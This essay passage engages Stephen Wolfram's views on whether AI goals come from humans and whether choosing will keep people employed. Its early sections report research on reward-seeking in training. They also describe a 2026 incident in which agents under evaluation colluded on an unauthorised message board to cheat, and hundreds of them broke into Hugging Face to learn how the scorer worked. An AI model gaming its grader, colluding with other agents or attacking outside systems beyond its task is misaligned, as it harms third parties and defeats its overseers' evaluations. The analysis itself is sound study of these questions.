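Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a joint project with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI safety group Redwood Research, aims to predict which traits will spread during training. Its framework breaks the change in a trait into the separate training pressures behind it. It predicts that, for a given amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* had earlier reached a similar conclusion from a toy mathematical model.

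If developers train a model on a hundred kinds of task, a trick that works on one kind gets reinforced about one time in a hundred, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced every time. Developers vary the training partly to keep models from learning narrow tricks like running right, but if the prediction holds, that variety could encourage reward-seeking instead.

### The Hugging Face attack

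In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges, when some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents had been trying to do. Two of the investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

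About 1,200 agents, each supposedly working alone, had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026). The attack grew out of this, and about 700 of the agents joined it. The report, as quoted in SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". Stealing the answers seems to have mattered less. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype not meant for release.

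People had asked these agents to pass the challenges. Nobody had asked them to organise or to attack another company, so they went well beyond their instructions. Their final goal is less certain. They may have broken in as a means of passing, in which case they were still pursuing a goal people had set, but by a method those people would have forbidden. Or training may have given them the goal of scoring well whatever the task was. The investigators had to judge motives largely from what the agents wrote, and a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match what drives its behaviour.

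Wolfram could fit all this into his argument. People wrote the graders, set the challenges and ran the training, so a drive for high scores came from outside the AI, just as a typed prompt does. A grader is also a kind of fitness function, which he has called the critical thing to define.

But people often define such measures badly. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions tend to mix what people want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it. Someone who wants a clean house might reward a robot for each gram of dust it picks up, and the robot could then do well by emptying its bag onto the floor and picking up the same dust again. The owner would have supplied that goal without wanting it.

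Wolfram concludes that humans keep the role of choosing, so he needs AI goals to come from human choices, not just from an outside cause. OpenAI caused the late version of o3 to follow its grader, but it did not choose a model that would break promises to satisfy the grader. The claim that AIs pursue only what people tell them to therefore looks false for at least some systems.

However, the learned goals found so far are narrow. A reward-seeker must at least believe that something is grading it, and it is unclear what it would do otherwise. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the tendency of current AIs to take unintended actions for a good score as "still somewhat incoherent". This tendency is less coherent than the persistent pursuit of a single aim that Yudkowsky fears. The o3 experiment can't settle how large the difference is, because it doesn't distinguish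 a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal.

### Who has the standing to decide

The computer scientist David Bau defends a conclusion close to Wolfram's without denying that AIs might have goals. In *The Art of Wanting* (2026), he expects AI to take over much of the intellectual work people do today and leave them with "the work of wanting", which is understanding what a choice would lead to, specifying it, and recognising whether the result is what one had in mind. He treats the question of whether an AI could do the wanting as well as a question about who gets to decide what matters.

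Bau compares an AI to a plant that grows towards the sun. In a sense the plant wants light, and is good at getting it, but its wants have no "normative authority", meaning that they don't count when people decide what should be done. Bau thinks the same will be true of AI however well it predicts what people want, because humans are the ones who live with the consequences.

Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, objected that he is himself "a plant growing towards the sun". He doubted that everyone has the rich inner process of wanting that Bau seemed to describe, or that behaviour like his own requires one. Bau replied that responsibility comes from having something to lose, not from inner richness. In Bau's view, people have a stake in what happens because they can be harmed, have short lives and leave the world to their children, whereas an AI has no stake.

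Having a stake can't fully explain who has authority. Cows can be harmed, but nobody consults them about urban planning. Judges have authority over cases in which they have no stake, and they are supposed to step aside if they do have one. Bau could plausibly reply that judges get their authority from a public that does have a stake, but then people could give authority to an AI in the same way.

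An AI's lack of a stake may not be permanent either. A commenter under Bau's essay suggested tying an agent's operation to a bank account, so that it would have to earn money to keep running. Bau could answer that running out of money doesn't harm the agent, but he would then need to say what harm is. He can't simply say that the agent feels nothing, because he has set inner experience aside.

Even so, his argument supports part of Wolfram's conclusion. If a model has learned to satisfy its grader, that alone gives nobody a reason to arrange the world to meet the grader's criteria, and the o3 results don't change this. People can still insist that the decision is theirs. Wolfram could agree, though perhaps only as a preference he shares with other humans, since he told Yudkowsky that there is no abstract way to establish what ought to happen.

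The argument can't show that humans will be the ones who decide. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without authority. People could also keep all the authority Bau claims for them and still leave nearly every decision to AIs, much as patients who have the right to refuse a treatment usually take what the doctor prescribes.

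## Whether choosing what to compute leaves work for humans

In his 2023 essay, Wolfram argues that work won't run out, because there will always be a frontier where someone has to choose. But this will keep many people employed only if the choosing takes a lot of human time and someone is willing to pay for it. People might keep the final say over AIs and still have no jobs, just as patients have the right to refuse a treatment but aren't paid for it.

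### Switchboards, clerks and the census

Wolfram's first example is the telephone switchboard. About a century ago, the spread of telephones created work for more and more operators, who connected calls by hand. Automatic switching ended that occupation but made possible a much larger telecommunications industry, which he says employs vastly more people than switchboards did. Computers likewise took over the arithmetic that accounting clerks used to do. Financial deals and regulations then became more complicated, which created new kinds of jobs. He expected ChatGPT to have a similar effect by making custom reports and letters easier to produce, which would create work for people who manage, analyse and check them.

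Wolfram tested this pattern on the US Census Bureau's records of occupations, which go back to 1850. Agriculture provided just over half of all jobs then and provides a few percent now. Construction and property maintenance came second in 1850 and have kept roughly the same share since. He presumes this is because automation allowed buildings to become more complex. Information technology grew from nothing in the mid-1950s, and occupations as a whole became more varied. Large changes in the number of jobs took decades, even when the inventions behind them were sudden. Wolfram also looked at surveys in which Americans recorded how they spent their days. Among people with paid work, average working hours hardly changed in half a century, although computers went from almost unknown to outnumbering people.

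This is good evidence that past automation did not leave the economy short of work. It is weaker evidence about what happened to the workers, and Wolfram acknowledges that there is often a delay and a change in the skills needed. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied his first example in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024). They found that American telephone operators whose city had changed to mechanical switching were less likely to be working ten years later, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations, but young women who entered the labour market after the change found other jobs.

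Projecting the pattern forward is also risky, because in the past people could always do many things that machines couldn't. For a while, new machines created work for horses too. Railways increased the demand for them, since goods still had to get to and from the station. But the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 25 million in about 1915 to around 3 million by 1960, because engines had become better at almost everything horses were used for. Wolfram could reply that people, unlike horses, decide what the machines should do. That is a real difference, but how many jobs it protects depends on how much work the deciding involves.

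### Weavers and designers

On his livestream of March 2026, Wolfram argued that automation creates more possibilities, and so more choices, which humans end up making. He guessed that such choices would make up a growing share of the economy. He had made a similar argument two years earlier in *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, an interview with Mangu-Ward (2024) for the magazine Reason, where he described technology as a "taller and taller platform" from which people can reach new things.

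Wolfram does expect many existing jobs to disappear. In the livestream he said the most endangered were mid-level white-collar jobs, where the work needs little judgement and mostly follows a set form. His main example was the programmer who turns a specification into code line by line. He thought people at the top of each profession were much safer because they are more often doing something for the first time.

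Wolfram compared the programmers to weavers at the time of the Jacquard loom, a machine of the early 1800s that wove patterns automatically. He guessed that people who did generic weaving lost their work, while those who decided where the birds and flowers went had more to do. The software equivalent of these designers is someone who works out what a system should do, without necessarily writing code. He suggests calling such people "computationalists" and expects many jobs for them.

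Wolfram added that he ought to look up what happened to the weavers. In Britain the power loom did them more harm than the Jacquard loom. The cotton industry had about 240,000 handloom weavers in 1820 and fewer than 10,000 by the early 1860s. Factories hired large numbers of people to tend the new looms, but most of that work wasn't design. A mill can print or weave one pattern over thousands of yards of cloth, so it needs few designers for each yard it sells. This is even more true of software, because copying it costs almost nothing. Cheaper production may lead people to want more designs, as he expects, but it also lets each designer serve more customers.

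In 2023 Wolfram forecast new jobs that included prompt engineers, who write instructions for AIs, and "AI psychologists", who would work out why an AI did what it did. By March 2026 he was saying that prompt engineering had been "somewhat automated" and that he didn't know whether AI psychology would become a big field. He also predicted the new task of analysing mass-produced text. That task has arisen, but an AI does it in the example he gave Mangu-Ward. A company has five points to make to a regulator, an AI expands them into a long document, and the regulator's own AI picks out the two things the regulator wants to know.

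### How large the frontier is

Wolfram says that when something unplanned comes up, people will have to go beyond "whatever automation was already set up". That is true of a telephone exchange, which can only switch calls. But an AI that can write new software may be able to deal with a surprise. Irreducibility doesn't rule this out, because it limits what anyone can predict, and a person can't predict any better than the AI can.

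AI now does a good deal of the work in computer security, Wolfram's own example of the frontier. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic described how its model Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. A computer can check each proof. One shows that certain test programs for a type of computer chip cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such work used to be very slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

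A proof covers only the property it states, so someone still has to decide which properties matter. But deciding that a program shouldn't crash was always a small part of the job, and AI has taken over the proving, which used to take years.

AI also creates unforeseen security problems, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but only three people carried out the outside investigation.

An endless frontier could employ very few people. The number working there is roughly the amount of new work that arises each year multiplied by the time it takes to automate that work. If, to use invented numbers, enough new tasks arise each year to occupy 100,000 people and each task takes 20 years to automate, about 2 million people will be working on such tasks at any one time. If each task takes one year to automate, only 100,000 will be, and new work would have to arise 20 times as fast to make up the difference.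 Irreducibility is compatible with both cases, since the frontier never disappears in either.

AI might also speed up the arrival of new tasks, and nobody knows by how much. But some of the new jobs exist to shorten the time before AI can do a task. CBS News' *AI is being taught how to do your job* (2026) describes a booming industry in which people teach AI to get better at all kinds of work. Those people have the sort of job Wolfram said would appear, and if they do it well, other people's jobs won't last as long.

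Comparative advantage, an idea from economics, would support Wolfram's argument here better than irreducibility does. Even if AIs can do everything better than people, computing power is limited, so it makes sense to use it where it helps most and leave other tasks to humans. Wolfram says something close to this when he points out that AIs will never have the resources to explore every path. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee any minimum wage level. If an AI can do an hour's work for two dollars, employers have little reason to pay a person more than that for the same work.

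### Choosing without pay

A lot of choosing is unpaid. Someone who picks a film or a holiday has to pay for it, and earns nothing for the choice. A podcaster earns money by choosing subjects, but only if enough people listen, and listeners have limited time. If AI lets everyone make what they want for themselves, there could be far more choices than there are now and fewer people who make a living from them.

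Wolfram would probably be less troubled by this than most people. He recalled anthropologists' accounts of a society with abundant food whose members spent their time on "ritual behavior". He suspected that preparing for the harvest festival felt as much like hard work to them as anything else. People might similarly find plenty to do in a world run by AIs. But this argument only addresses how people would fill their days. They would still need some other source of income, such as a share in the AIs' profits or payments from the state.

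The surveys he cites are less encouraging about life without a job. American men who do no paid work had recently come to spend an average of nearly six hours a day on television, games and computers. Many of these men are retired or ill, so they may not be a good guide to what healthy people of working age would do. Wolfram himself said in the livestream that making life easy for people who haven't worked out what they want tends to end "rather poorly".

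### Pure mathematics as a test

Mathematics is a useful test of his view because AI has become extremely good at proving theorems and hardly any pure mathematics has a practical purpose that would determine what to work on. In *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*, Wolfram (2026) says he is getting impatient with suggestions that people should hand the subject over to machines. He remembers similar talk when Mathematica came out. The program did take over symbolic integration, a staple of calculus courses, but he says this raised the level of mathematics people could do.

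He finds modern AI most useful for searching what mathematicians already know. A human has typically read hundreds of papers, whereas an AI has in effect read millions and can easily try combinations of their results. He accepts that AI can automate things people used to have to do themselves. But he thinks great mathematics is defined above all by its questions, and that the human imagination that guides "what questions to ask" is at the core of the subject.

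Some of the year's best-known results fit that description. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November by working with Claude. The formal proof is 17 million lines of code. Bernhard Riemann posed the question, which concerns prime numbers, in 1859.

In the same month Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Researchers had wanted such a method for decades. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

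Humans supplied the question in both cases, as Wolfram says they must. But they had supplied it long before, and one good question can keep researchers busy for generations. Khanna and his colleagues were left mostly with checking and explaining, which isn't the work Wolfram expects to remain. The paper also counts against his claim in the livestream that research can't be "fire-and-forget" because somebody has to make strategic decisions along the way. The AI seems to have made most of those decisions on this problem. Wolfram may still be right about open-ended research, where people don't know in advance what they are looking for.

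AI is starting to lead research outside mathematics too. Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and people led the other 74%, so humans still had plenty to choose. But Claude's share grew quickly, and supervising a project may take much less time than leading it.

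The philosopher Toby Ord makes Wolfram's point, but with a time limit. He writes in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that human mathematicians will have deep work to do "until AI can learn which questions to ask" and invent whole new fields. The limit matters because an AI might learn to ask good questions by studying which ones mathematicians have found worthwhile.

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Braverman allows that AI may propose good questions but thinks humans would still be needed, because a machine cannot decide what matters "to *us*". He compares mathematicians to gold appraisers. If someone discovered at noon how to make gold and its price had collapsed by dinner, nobody would accuse the appraisers of unfairly changing their standards. He says mathematicians are likewise entitled to value proofs less once machines can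 produce them easily.

The comparison supports mathematicians' right to judge, but its implications for their jobs are rather alarming, because cheap gold would ruin the miners and most mathematicians have built their careers on finding proofs. Braverman argues separately for keeping the profession large. He says a community can judge mathematics credibly only if many of its members are doing it, and that society needs mathematically trained people in many places to keep humans in charge of machines. He also points out that the whole US academic research community in mathematics is only about 8,000 people, so supporting it is cheap. These are good reasons for a government to keep paying mathematicians, but a government could ignore them.

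Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University, predicts in *Opinion 196* (2026) that mathematics will become like chess, with about fifty professional "math grandmasters" competing in tournaments while everyone else proves theorems in their spare time. That would be less of a break with the past than it sounds. *Math after AI* (2026) notes that states began to pay scientists for pure research only in the seventeenth century, and that Pierre de Fermat supported himself by working in law. Wolfram's claim about human imagination could be entirely true even if, as Zeilberger predicts, almost nobody earns a living from mathematics.

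Other mathematicians expect the profession to change rather than shrink to almost nothing. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, report that AI can now produce a decent result within an hour. They therefore want departments to give less weight to papers when hiring and more to talks, discussion and oral examinations. Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, argues that mathematics will continue to thrive, partly because people need it to use AI safely. He recalls telling audiences as late as January that AI had not had a substantial impact on the subject.

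Younger mathematicians are less confident. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026). About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all the respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. These are expectations, and universities may not cut posts as fast as their students fear. But if students leave because they expect poor prospects, the profession loses them even if they were wrong.

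### Jobs outside mathematics

Wider US figures also suggest trouble for people starting their careers. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from companies hiring fewer people, not from layoffs. The study rightly treats AI as only a possible cause, because a comparison with an old trend can't separate the effects of AI from those of high interest rates or offshoring.

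*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, looks more closely at AI by comparing college majors by their exposure to it. For the most exposed new graduates, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. AI may not explain all of this either, because a slump in one industry can hurt graduates in the majors that feed it. But the pattern is consistent with AI taking over the routine work that companies used to give beginners.

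Wolfram's division between the middle and the top of a profession would have a problem if companies stopped hiring beginners. People usually learn good judgement by doing years of more routine work, so companies might eventually run short of people who are good at deciding what to build. Wolfram answers that education should teach people to think broadly and work out which questions are worth asking. Nobody yet knows whether a course can replace ten years of experience on the job.

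Some forecasts are more hopeful. The consultancy McKinsey expects that the US could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. According to *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), about 11 million workers in declining occupations may have to move to new ones, and only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also expects jobs to change radically, but he argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work. This agrees with Wolfram's finding that large shifts in employment take decades.

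Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up* (2026) warns that standard data may not capture occupations created by new technologies well. That could lead people to underestimate how much of the new work Wolfram describes already exists, though people in those occupations still count as employed.

Even the hopeful forecast only partly supports the idea that choosing will keep people in work. Ramírez and colleagues expect much of the growth to be in healthcare, construction and management. Managers do choose goals, but nurses and builders mostly have work because machines can't yet do it or because people prefer a human. Wolfram is sure that robots will eventually take over most of today's manual jobs. He is less certain about jobs where people value a human presence, such as caring and teaching. If patients continue to want human nurses, that preference could keep far more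 people employed than deciding what AIs should do.
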